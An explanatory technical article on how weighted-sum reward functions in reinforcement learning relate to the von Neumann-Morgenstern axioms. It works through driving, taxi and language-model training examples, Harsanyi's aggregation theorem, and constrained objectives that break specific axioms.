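# Weighted-sum reward functions and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

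## What are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and what is a weighted-sum reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that scores what it did, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards in future. Engineers use this method to train robots, self-driving cars and the language models behind chatbots. The reward often has to reflect several aims at once. A self-driving car, for example, should make progress, avoid collisions and give its passengers a comfortable ride. A common way to combine such aims is to score each one, multiply each score by a weight and add the results, which produces a weighted-sum reward.

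The von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) axioms are four conditions on preferences between gambles. They come from economics, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published them in the 1940s. A person chooses as if to maximise the average of some number attached to each outcome if, and only if, their preferences meet all four conditions.

The two subjects are connected because a reinforcement learner also maximises the average of a number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true, and the four axioms are most of the conditions they found.

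### Agents, policies and returns

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent is in some state, which for a car would be its position and speed, the road ahead and the traffic nearby. The agent takes an action, such as braking or turning the wheel, and the state changes, partly by chance. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a drive from the garage to the airport.

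Each step of a trajectory brings a reward. Writing r(t) for the reward at step t, the return of the trajectory is

G = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + ...

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 all steps count equally. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value. Chance enters every trajectory, so the agent aims for the highest expected return: the average over all the trajectories that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

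### The weighted sum

Call the measured quantities signals, and write them r1 to rk. The weighted-sum reward at each step is

r = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wk·rk

where w1 to wk are the weights. Penalties enter as negative signals. The formula is linear, so an extra unit of discomfort costs the same whether the car is ahead of schedule or behind it.

Driving research often uses such sums. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the signals in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the papers they reviewed add the terms directly, which is a weighted sum with every weight equal to one. Others tune the weights by hand or estimate them from recordings of expert drivers. The signals can be very specific. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists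 penalties for jittery steering and for following too closely, and a small bonus for each step without a collision.

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) train simulated cars with a weighted-sum reward that gives 1 point for reaching the destination. It subtracts 3.0 points for a collision, plus a further 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. At each step, it also subtracts 0.05 points for each comfort limit the car breaks, with limits on forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Smaller terms cover lane-keeping and similar behaviour. The two-part collision penalty fits the formula because the occurrence of a collision and the speed at impact count as separate signals.

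The weights determine how much each signal counts relative to the others. A crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 4 points, the same as 80 comfort violations, ignoring discounting. The simulator runs at ten steps a second, so 80 violations amount to eight seconds of driving with one comfort limit broken.

Distelzweig and colleagues also use reward weights to produce different driving styles. They train one neural network that takes the weights as an input, then fix the weights to get an aggressive or a cautious driver. The table shows some of the values.

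| Signal | Fixed reward | Aggressive driver | Cautious driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Collision, before the speed term | −3.0 | −0.2 | −3.0 |
| Each comfort limit broken, per step | −0.05 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Crash at 10 metres per second, in total | −4.0 | −1.2 | −4.0 |

The same terms apply to language-model training. The state is the user's question plus the text written so far, an action adds the next token (a word or word fragment), and a trajectory is a finished response. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the weighted sum as common practice when a model trains on several rewards. In its mathematics experiments, one signal is 1 if the final answer is correct, and another is 1 if the response stays within 4,000 tokens. Format is the other usual signal. *Think Right* (2025) combines correctness, format and length in one reward, with a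 high value on correctness so that it stays the main aim. An early version that simply favoured short responses reduced accuracy as well as length, so the length signal had to be softened. The weights vary a good deal between projects. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish and French, gives format a weight of 0.1 and use of the right language a weight of 0.2.

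For school-level arithmetic problems, *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) lists 2.0 points for a correct answer, 0.5 each for complete tags, the expected structure and the presence of a number, and 0.1 each for a non-empty reasoning block and a non-empty answer block. A response that meets all the other criteria earns a total of 3.7 points if its answer is correct and 1.7 if it is wrong.

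### A policy is a lottery over trajectories

In this theory, a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, describe the basic situation, in which a player picks one lottery from several and then receives an outcome drawn from it. The outcomes can be anything, and in reinforcement learning the natural choice is whole trajectories.

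Bowling and colleagues explain that a policy and an environment together produce a lottery over trajectories. The environment gives the probability of each new observation given everything so far, and the policy gives the probability of each action. Multiplying these probabilities across all steps gives the probability of the whole trajectory.

Suppose a car's policy at an amber light is to brake with probability 0.9 and drive on with probability 0.1, and driving on leads to a crash 2% of the time. The policy then gives a lottery over three outcomes: stopping safely with probability 0.9, crossing safely with probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, and crashing with probability 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Choosing between policies means choosing between such lotteries, so an account of rational preference between lotteries applies directly to the choice of a policy.

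### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. The mixture pA + (1−p)C is the lottery that runs A with probability p and C otherwise. For example, a weighted coin tossed before a car leaves the garage could decide which of two policies will control the car that day. The statements below follow Bowling and colleagues.

**Completeness.** For all lotteries A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.

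Under the completeness axiom, a designer comparing a smooth, slow driving policy with a quick, jerky one must either prefer one or judge them equally good. The axiom doesn't allow the designer to have no view, which is different from being indifferent.

**Transitivity.** For all A, B and C, if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Transitivity requires that if the motorway is at least as good as the ring road, and the ring road is at least as good as the city centre, then the motorway is at least as good as the city centre. Preferences can form a cycle when the criterion changes from one comparison to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three cars, in which speed decides between one pair, safety between another and beauty between the last.

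**Independence.** For all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

Under the independence axiom, a designer who prefers the careful policy to the fast one must still prefer it when both cars face the same 10% chance of a flat battery before they leave the garage. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, because whatever the two options share doesn't affect which one is preferred.

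**Continuity.** For all A, B and C with A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a p between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

If crossing the junction safely is best, stopping is in the middle and crashing is worst, then there is some probability of a safe crossing, called the indifference point, at which trying to cross is exactly as good as stopping.

Continuity is a substantive assumption about preferences. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that no gain is worth even a tiny chance of it. A designer who regards a crash that way prefers stopping to any gamble that could end in a crash, but prefers the gamble if the chance of a crash is zero. No probability makes the designer indifferent between the two, so the axiom fails. Many people would say they regard death that way, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar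 bill, accepting a tiny chance of being hit by a car.

### The theorem

The vNM theorem states that preferences between lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least its expected value under B.

The functions whose expected values represent the same preferences as u are exactly those of the form a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any constant.

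The indifference point turns a preference into a number. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. We are free to choose the utilities of Amsterdam and Cardiff, the end points of the scale, but they then determine Bangkok's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4 × 3/4 + 1 = 4.

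The same arithmetic also works backwards, from a reward to the risks it makes acceptable. In the amber-light example, suppose that the utility is the return, leaving comfort aside. Crossing safely is worth 1, stopping is worth 0.95 because the car reaches its destination a little later, and a crash at 10 metres per second is worth −4, as under the fixed driving reward above. Driving on and stopping are equally good when p, the probability of crossing safely, satisfies p·1 + (1−p)·(−4) = 0.95, which gives p = 0.99. Under these weights the car should drive on only if the chance of a crash is below 1%. At this junction it is 2%, so the best policy is to stop. With the aggressive driver's figure of −1.2 for the crash, the threshold rises to about 2.3%, and driving on becomes the better choice. The choice between a weight of 3.0 and 0.2 therefore determines how much danger is acceptable to save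 a few seconds.

Uniqueness also shows which changes to a reward are harmless. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking of policies, but multiplying only the comfort weight by ten does, because a crash at 10 metres per second would then be penalized as much as 8 comfort violations instead of 80.

The added constant applies to the utility of the whole trajectory. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change preferences between trajectories of different lengths. Without discounting, an extra 0.1 per step gives a 100-step trip 5 points more than a 50-step trip, which is a strong incentive to take longer if arriving earns only 1 point. Bowling and colleagues therefore find that the per-step reward is unique only up to a positive scale factor. The four vNM axioms guarantee only a utility for each whole trajectory. A fifth axiom, about how preferences behave when an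 extra step comes before a trajectory, is needed to guarantee that this utility breaks down into rewards that depend only on the latest step.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone says that a reward function "violates the axioms". They could have any of three questions in mind:

- Does the ranking of lotteries that the agent's objective produces obey the axioms?
- Do the designer's own preferences obey them?
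- Do the two rankings agree?

The objective of maximising a fixed weighted sum in expectation always satisfies the axioms, whatever the weights and whatever the designer wants. Even a reward that gives a car points for hitting pedestrians satisfies them. Satisfying the axioms also does not ensure that training finds the policy with the highest expected reward. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and cut the weight on length to 0.75 and then to 0.5. On a set of competition problems, the share of over-long responses from a model trained with a standard algorithm changed by less than half a percentage point.

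The designer's preferences are separate, and they may concern things the agent never sees, such as complaints that passengers send in a week later. Bowling and colleagues treat this as its own setting, in which one party holds the goal and another learns to pursue it. Their example is an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If the company that runs the taxi cannot say whether a slightly safer policy is better than a slightly faster one, and would not call them equal either, its preferences are incomplete even before anyone writes a reward function.

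People usually care whether the two rankings agree. In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) uses "reward specification" to mean giving an agent its reward function, and asks how to make that reward capture what people intend. A reward can satisfy every axiom and still fail to do this. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one driving policy on a simple reward with terms for collisions, leaving the road and reaching the destination, but none for comfort. They then graded it with a benchmark score that is zero for a failed trip and otherwise a weighted sum of comfort, lane alignment and lane centring. Both the reward and the score give each trip a number and average the results, so both rankings obey the axioms. The rankings still differ on a smooth trip and a jerky one that both arrive safely. In the harder scenarios, against standard simulated traffic,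 the trained policy reached its destination 80% of the time with a comfort score of 28 out of 100. A rule-based planner scored 91 for comfort but reached the destination only 25% of the time.

The arithmetic reward in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* gives a similar result in theory. A model that always answers correctly but ignores the required layout would earn 2.5 points per problem (2.0 for the answer and 0.5 for the presence of a number). A model with perfect layout would earn 1.7 points plus 2.0 times its success rate, so it would earn the same 2.5 points by getting only 40% of the problems right. The weights are coherent, but they rank these two models equally, and it is hard to believe that anyone has that preference.

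If the designer's preferences break an axiom and the agent's objective obeys all four, they must rank some pair of lotteries differently, and no adjustment of the weights will remove every difference. If both obey the axioms and still disagree, the fault lies in the choice of signals or weights. The designer may not notice a disagreement for a long time, because a given environment makes only some lotteries available. For example, on roads where every policy gives an equally smooth ride, a reward with no comfort term ranks policies exactly as a designer who cares about comfort would. The disagreement appears only when the car moves to rougher streets.

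## Does a weighted sum with fixed weights satisfy the axioms?

An agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed weighted sum satisfies the four axioms. However, preferences can satisfy all four axioms even when no weighted sum of the signals represents them. A weighted sum must represent them if we also require the agent to be indifferent between lotteries that have the same expected value on every signal.

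### Why the axioms hold

Let G(τ) be the return of trajectory τ under the weighted-sum reward. A lottery A gives each trajectory a probability A(τ), so its expected return is

U(A) = Σ A(τ)·G(τ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories. Suppose that the weights are fixed and finite, and that every expected return is a finite number. Running A with probability p and C otherwise gives trajectory τ the probability p·A(τ) + (1−p)·C(τ), and therefore

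U(pA + (1−p)C) = p·U(A) + (1−p)·U(C).

So U is linear in the probabilities. The objective ranks A at least as high as B exactly when U(A) ≥ U(B), and each axiom follows.

**Completeness.** Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other.

**Transitivity.** If U(A) ≥ U(B) and U(B) ≥ U(C), then U(A) ≥ U(C).

A weighted sum with fixed weights satisfies **independence**. When A and B are each mixed with the same C, using the same p, the C terms cancel and the mixtures' utilities differ by p·(U(A) − U(B)). Since p is positive, the mixtures rank in the same order as A and B.

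**Continuity.** If U(A) ≥ U(B) ≥ U(C) and U(A) > U(C), then a mixture that gives A with probability p = (U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)) and C otherwise is exactly as good as B. If U(A) = U(C), all three are equally good and any p works.

This proof is the easy half of the vNM theorem, as the blog post *A fungibility theorem* points out. The harder half constructs the utility function from the axioms. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives that construction in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

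The two suppositions in the proof matter. If a designer gives crashes an infinite penalty, any policy with some chance of a crash has an expected return of minus infinity. Crossing safely is better than stopping, but if each comes with a 10% chance of a crash, both have an expected return of minus infinity, so independence fails. Continuity fails too, as it does for a designer who accepts no risk of a crash.

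Expected returns are finite whenever the signals are bounded and γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a signal that never exceeds 1 per step can't have a discounted total above 100. Without discounting, an endless trajectory can have an infinite total. If one signal's expected total is plus infinity and another's is minus infinity, their sum is undefined and completeness fails. Quatmann and Katoen (2020) rule out infinite gains in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* by assuming that each objective's expected value has a finite upper limit.

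### Weighting the steps or weighting the totals

A designer can add up the weighted signals at each step and train on the result, or estimate each signal's expected return separately and weight those. The two methods agree if all the signals share one discount factor. Write R1 for the discounted total of the first signal along a trajectory, R2 for the second, and so on. Regrouping the terms of the return by signal instead of by step gives

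G = w1·R1 + w2·R2 + ... + wk·Rk

and, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations,

E[G] = w1·E[R1] + w2·E[R2] + ... + wk·E[Rk].

The second equation holds even if the signals are correlated. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to reduce a problem with several signals and fixed weights to ordinary reinforcement learning with one reward. If the signals have different discount factors, the weighted total is still one number per trajectory, but it generally isn't the discounted sum of a single reward.

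Suppose the car brakes at the amber light with probability 0.9, crosses safely with probability 0.098 and crashes with probability 0.002. Stopping is worth 0.95, a safe crossing is worth 1, and a crash carries a penalty of 4. The expected reward for arriving is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.098 × 1 = 0.953. Subtracting the expected crash penalty of 0.002 × 4 = 0.008 leaves 0.945. Averaging the returns of the three outcomes directly also gives 0.945.

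A weighted sum therefore ranks policies only by their expected totals. Two policies with the same expected progress, comfort and collisions tie, even if one is always either quick and smooth or slow and jerky while the other is sometimes quick but jerky or slow but smooth.

### A goal that no weights fit

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) describes a robot taxi that works in two neighbourhoods, A and B. The taxi starts in A and has three time intervals left before it must recharge. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one interval, as does driving empty between them. The two signals count rides in A and rides in B. The taxi finishes with (3, 0) if it stays in A, (0, 2) if it leaves for B at once, and (1, 1) if it serves one ride in A, crosses over and serves one in B.

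Suppose the company wants each shift to serve both neighbourhoods, and so ranks (1, 1) first. For (1, 1) to beat (3, 0), the weights must satisfy w1 + w2 > 3·w1, so w2 > 2·w1. For it to beat (0, 2), they must satisfy w1 + w2 > 2·w2, so w1 > w2. No non-negative weights satisfy both conditions.

Negative weights can put (1, 1) first. Weights of −1 and −1.5 give (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) totals of −3, −2.5 and −3. But every ride then lowers the total, so the taxi would do best to carry nobody. If carrying nobody is one of the options, no weights, positive or negative, put (1, 1) first.

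If the two totals are multiplied instead of added, the product is 0 for (3, 0), 1 for (1, 1) and 0 for (0, 2), so the balanced shift ranks highest. The proof above requires only that each trajectory has one finite number, not that G is a weighted sum. It therefore still holds with the product in place of G, and a taxi that maximises the expected product satisfies all four axioms. This shows that preferences can satisfy the axioms even when no weights fit them.

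Peng and colleagues use the square root of the product, which economists call Nash social welfare and use as a measure of fairness. The product and its square root rank guaranteed outcomes identically but can disagree about gambles. Suppose the choice on a longer shift is between a guaranteed (1, 1) and a gamble that has a 30% chance of (2, 2) and otherwise gives (0, 0). The gamble has a higher expected product (1.2 against 1) but a lower expected square root (0.6 against 1). Both functions are valid utilities, and the company has to decide which matches its attitude to risk.

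No positive weights can represent the company's preferences. Suppose the taxi stays in A with probability 1/3 and leaves for B at once with probability 2/3. Its expected totals are 1 ride in A and 4/3 rides in B, which is as good as (1, 1) on the first signal and better on the second. This lottery therefore has a higher weighted sum than (1, 1) under any positive weights. The company would still reject it, because no single shift would serve both neighbourhoods.

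*A fungibility theorem* uses such mixtures to argue for weights. If random mixtures of policies are always available, then a policy maximises some non-negative weighted sum whenever no other policy has a higher expected total on one signal and at least as high a total on the rest. The post concludes that a person with several values has a reason to pick weights and stick to them. That conclusion holds for someone who cares about the expected total of each value, but the taxi company doesn't. Commenters on the post add that the weights may have to change when the options change, so the theorem doesn't give one fixed reward for every situation.

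### When the axioms do force a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, published the best-known result on this question. It was about how a society's preferences should depend on those of its members. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for reinforcement learning, where the "members" can be an agent's separate objectives. The theorem has three assumptions:

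- For each signal, the ranking of lotteries by that signal alone satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The overall ranking satisfies the vNM axioms.
- Two lotteries that tie on every signal also tie overall. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

If V1 to Vk are utilities for the separate signals and V is a utility for the overall ranking, then there are fixed weights and a constant c such that

V = c + w1·V1 + w2·V2 + ... + wk·Vk.

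If each signal ranks lotteries by expected return, the first assumption holds and the formula is the weighted sum of expected returns.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the theorem using an example of dividing fruit between two people, and the same steps work for two signals. We rescale each signal's utility to run from 0 at worst to 1 at best. We write (a, s) for an outcome with utility a on the first signal and s on the second, and set V(0, 0) = 0.

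First compare two tosses of a fair coin. One gives (a, s) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and the other gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, s) on tails. On the first signal, each toss has a half chance of a and a half chance of 0. On the second, each has a half chance of s and a half chance of 0. The tosses tie on both signals, so they tie overall, which means that

½·V(a, s) + ½·V(0, 0) = ½·V(a, 0) + ½·V(0, s)

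and hence V(a, s) = V(a, 0) + V(0, s).

Next compare the certain outcome (a, 0) with a lottery that gives (1, 0) with probability a and (0, 0) otherwise. The first signal has an expected utility of a either way, and the second is always 0. Another tie gives V(a, 0) = a·V(1, 0), and the same reasoning gives V(0, s) = s·V(0, 1). Together,

V(a, s) = V(1, 0)·a + V(0, 1)·s

which is a weighted sum with weights V(1, 0) and V(0, 1).

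This version needs every combination of a and s to be possible. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a proof without that requirement. In their example, an equal chance of two outcomes ties on every signal with an equal chance of two others, so three of the overall utilities determine the fourth. They also mention that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which led later economists to write several new proofs.

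The first step of the proof fails for the product of the taxi's totals. A coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) and one between (1, 0) and (0, 1) both average half a ride in each neighbourhood, but the expected product is ½ for the first and 0 for the second. So the product violates Pareto indifference, although it satisfies the vNM axioms.

A designer considering a weighted sum should therefore ask whether it matters which good results occur together. If a car company doesn't mind whether its smooth trips are also its quick ones, and cares only about the expected total of each signal, a weighted sum is the only objective that fits its preferences and the axioms. The taxi company does mind, so a weighted sum doesn't fit its preferences. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, describes a similar dispute about people, in which someone who values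 equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject Pareto conditions on lotteries.

Another way to favour the balanced shift while keeping all three assumptions is to score each neighbourhood by the square root of its rides and add the scores. The three outcomes then get about 1.73 for (3, 0), 2 for (1, 1) and 1.41 for (0, 2). This is a weighted sum with equal weights, but of the square roots of the ride counts instead of the counts. However, each signal no longer ranks lotteries by expected rides. One certain ride in A now scores 1, while a half chance of two rides scores only 0.71, although the expected number of rides is the same.

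### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can be zero or negative under Pareto indifference. Pitis prefers this weak condition because it lets the overall ranking go against a sociopath's wishes. A stronger condition makes every weight positive by requiring that one lottery be better overall than another if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one.

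Peitler and Schlag add further conditions, including that it must not matter which individual holds which preference, and arrive at equal weights on utilities that each run from 0 to 1. For the taxi's three outcomes, with each neighbourhood's utility proportional to its rides, (3, 0) and (0, 2) each score 1 and (1, 1) scores 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, so the balanced shift still comes last.

An overall utility that violates the Pareto conditions only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers an overall utility that sometimes ranks one lottery below another even though the first is at least as good on every signal. If the gap in overall utility never exceeds ε in such cases, then some weighted sum plus a constant is within ε/2 of the overall utility everywhere.

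This guarantee is useless in the taxi example. The coin toss that stays in A a third of the time is at least as good as (1, 1) on both signals, but its expected product is 0 instead of 1, so ε is 1 and the guaranteed distance is ½. Giving every outcome a reward of ½ would be just as close, and no non-negative weights can get closer.

The additive form doesn't depend on all four axioms either. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) extends Harsanyi's result to preferences that lack continuity and completeness. With finitely many individuals, the overall ranking still follows expected total utility, although each utility may have to be a grid of numbers rather than a single number.

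The assumption of shared probabilities is harder to drop. Harsanyi's theorem requires every signal's ranking and the overall ranking to use the same probability for each outcome. This condition holds automatically when one simulator generates the trajectories and computes all the signals from them. It can fail when the signals represent people, who may assign different probabilities to the same outcome.

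Suppose the taxi has two owners. One puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 20% and the other at 80%. They bet $10, each backing their own forecast. Each expects to gain $6, so both prefer to bet, but an agent that maximises the sum of their incomes is indifferent because the money only changes hands. According to Peitler and Schlag, the economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when beliefs differ in this way, no overall ranking can both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility under a single set of beliefs.

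Pitis suggests that the agent should apply its own probabilities to everyone's preferences, especially if it has better information than they do. Greaves cites a supporting argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have the final say on their tastes, but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference. On that view, the agent can ignore the owners' enthusiasm for the bet.

### Inside or outside the expectation

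Once a designer chooses a non-linear function u, such as the product, the result depends on where it goes in the calculation. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two objectives:

- the expected scalarised return, E[u(R1, ..., Rk)], which applies u to each trajectory's totals and then averages;
- the scalarised expected return, u(E[R1], ..., E[Rk]), which averages the totals and then applies u.

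*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of applying u to the signals at every step and summing the results. In its example of a car that hits things, the risk of injury rises faster than the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps don't add up to one violent crash, so u should be applied at the step where each impact happens.

If u is a weighted sum, all these objectives have the same best policy. If u is a product, the taxi's policies score as follows.

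| Policy | Expected rides in A and B | Sum with equal weights | Product at each step, then summed | Expected product of totals | Product of expected totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ride in each | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave for B at once | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between staying in A and leaving for B | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

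The objectives in every column except the last assign one number to each trajectory and average those numbers, so they satisfy the axioms. This includes the product at each step, even though it is useless here because no single step includes a ride in both neighbourhoods.

The scores in the last column violate independence. Staying in A and leaving for B both score 0, so they are equally good. Independence then requires that mixing each of them half and half with leaving for B give two equally good mixtures. But the first mixture is the coin toss, which scores 1.5, and the second is just leaving for B, which scores 0.

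Strictly preferring a coin toss between actions to every single action violates the axioms, because a mixture's utility is an average of its parts' utilities and can't exceed all of them. Kim and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this happens, with three actions and the product again as the measure. An even mix of the first and third actions has expected totals whose product is 25, which beats every deterministic policy, but each trajectory the mix produces has a product of 9. If the product is instead computed for each trajectory and then averaged, the best choice is the second action, which gives 16 every time.

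Harsanyi's theorem explains why this failure is general. An objective that depends only on expected totals satisfies Pareto indifference, because it gives policies with equal expected totals the same value. If it also satisfied the vNM axioms, it would have to rank policies as some weighted sum does. Applying a function outside the expectation is therefore compatible with the axioms only if the resulting ranking matches that of a weighted sum, as it does when the function cubes the sum.

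Vamplew and colleagues still recommend the outside position when what matters is the average over many episodes. Mertens and colleagues compare a company that processes many videos a day, and cares about average speed and power use, with a patient who will have a treatment once.

The taxi company could be in the first position. Suppose it plans 1,000 shifts and cares only about the product of the final totals. If half the shifts stay in A and half leave for B, it ends with 1,500 rides in A and 1,000 in B, for a product of 1.5 million. A thousand balanced shifts give only 1 million. The outcome is now the whole run of shifts, and the product again assigns one number to each run, so the axioms hold. Randomising also loses its advantage, because alternating between the neighbourhoods gives exactly 1,500,000, whereas tossing a coin before each shift gives 1,498,500 on average.

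Some goals involve several timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues describe an employer who schedules work with toxic substances and must monitor each worker's daily, monthly and long-run doses. Kim and colleagues' method allows non-linear functions both inside and outside the expectation. The inner function is compatible with the axioms, but a non-linear outer function generally reintroduces the violation.

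Keeping the function inside the expectation also has a drawback, because the best action can then depend on the past. Peng and colleagues imagine an agent with totals of (0, 10) so far, which must choose between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). The products for the futures alone are 1 and 0, so the first looks better. With the past totals added, the products are 1 × 11 = 11 and 10 × 10 = 100, so the second is better.

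For the same reason, no Markov reward based only on the taxi's neighbourhood and action can rank the balanced shift first. Let a ride in A earn a, a ride in B earn b, and crossing from A to B earn t. The balanced shift beats two rides in A followed by crossing only if t + γ·b > a + γ·t, and it beats crossing followed by two rides in B only if a + γ·t > t + γ·b. These two inequalities contradict each other for every discount factor above zero. The product satisfies the four vNM axioms but not the fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues needed for Markov rewards.

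The remedy is to include the running totals in the state. Kim and colleagues then set the reward at each step to u of the totals after the step minus u of the totals before it. These differences add up to u of the final totals. On the balanced shift, the rewards are 0 for the ride in A, 0 for crossing over and 1 for the ride in B. Standard algorithms can train on this reward.

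## Which ways of combining signals break which axiom?

Designers often combine signals in ways other than a fixed weighted sum. Setting a budget for one signal breaks independence and continuity. Maximising whichever signal is lowest breaks independence, and giving safety strict priority over other signals breaks continuity. Counting how many signals favour each option breaks transitivity, and leaving the weights unspecified breaks completeness.

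Most of these rules compare policies by the expected total of each signal, so each option in the examples below is a short list of these totals. A 50/50 mix of two options has the average of their lists.

### Budgets and targets

A constrained objective maximises the expected total of one signal while keeping another's within a set limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives the example of a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while running cheaply and smoothly.

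Suppose a company wants the highest expected reward from a self-driving van, with an expected cost of at most 0.5. The van can drive fast, drive slowly or stay parked. The company prefers any option within the limit to any option over it, and of two options over the limit, it prefers the one with the lower expected cost.

| Option | Expected reward | Expected cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
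| Fast | 10 | 1 | No |
| Slow | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Even mix of Fast and Stop | 5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Even mix of Slow and Stop | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Even mix of Slow and Fast | 5.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Slow beats Fast because Fast is over the budget. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the van goes out. Driving fast on heads and stopping on tails has an expected reward of 5 and just meets the budget. Driving slowly on heads and stopping on tails has an expected reward of only 0.5. The mix with Fast therefore beats the mix with Slow, which violates independence because Slow beats Fast and both mixes contain the same half chance of Stop.

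Continuity fails with the same three options. Slow is better than Stop and Stop is better than Fast, so continuity requires some mix of Slow and Fast to be exactly as good as Stop. If the van drives slowly with probability p and fast otherwise, its expected reward is p + 10(1−p) = 10 − 9p and its expected cost is 1 − p. When p is at least 0.5, the mix is within the budget and has a reward of at least 1, so it is better than Stop. When p is below 0.5, the mix is over the budget and is worse than Stop. No value of p makes the mix exactly as good as Stop.

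Bowling and colleagues demonstrate the failure of independence in a small environment with two actions and four possible trajectories. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the point to an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. The budget limits average risk, so a way of foraging too dangerous to use every day may be acceptable on half of all days. The van's coin flip meets its budget only until the coin lands. After heads, Fast is over the budget again, and reversals of this kind can leave an agent without a stable policy.

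Szepesvári's own example has a similar reversal within one environment. An agent starts in a left or right state, and only its first step counts. On the left, it can stay for 0 on both signals, or move right for +1 on the main signal and −1 on the constrained one. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both. The expected total of the constrained signal must be at least 0.

If the agent always starts on the left, moving would break the constraint, so it must stay. If it starts on each side half the time, the +1 from the right offsets the −1 for moving, so it should always move. If it starts on the left three quarters of the time, the best policy moves with probability 1/3. So the best action on the left depends on how often the agent starts on the right, where it has no choice. Independence rules this out because what happens on the right is the same under every policy.

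The best policy under the budget is the even mix of Slow and Fast, but replacing the budget with a fixed penalty on cost never makes that mix the only best policy. With the penalty, the van maximises reward − λ × cost for some fixed λ, so Fast scores 10 − λ, Slow scores 1 and Stop scores 0. Fast alone is best when λ is below 9, and Slow alone is best when it is above 9. At exactly 9, Fast, Slow and every mix of the two score 1, so the van could drive fast every time and use twice its budget.

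The penalty of 9 is the optimal Lagrange multiplier for this budget, which is the standard choice in optimisation theory. Szepesvári explains that even this penalty can fail, because a single Markov reward always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but under a constraint sometimes every best policy must randomise.

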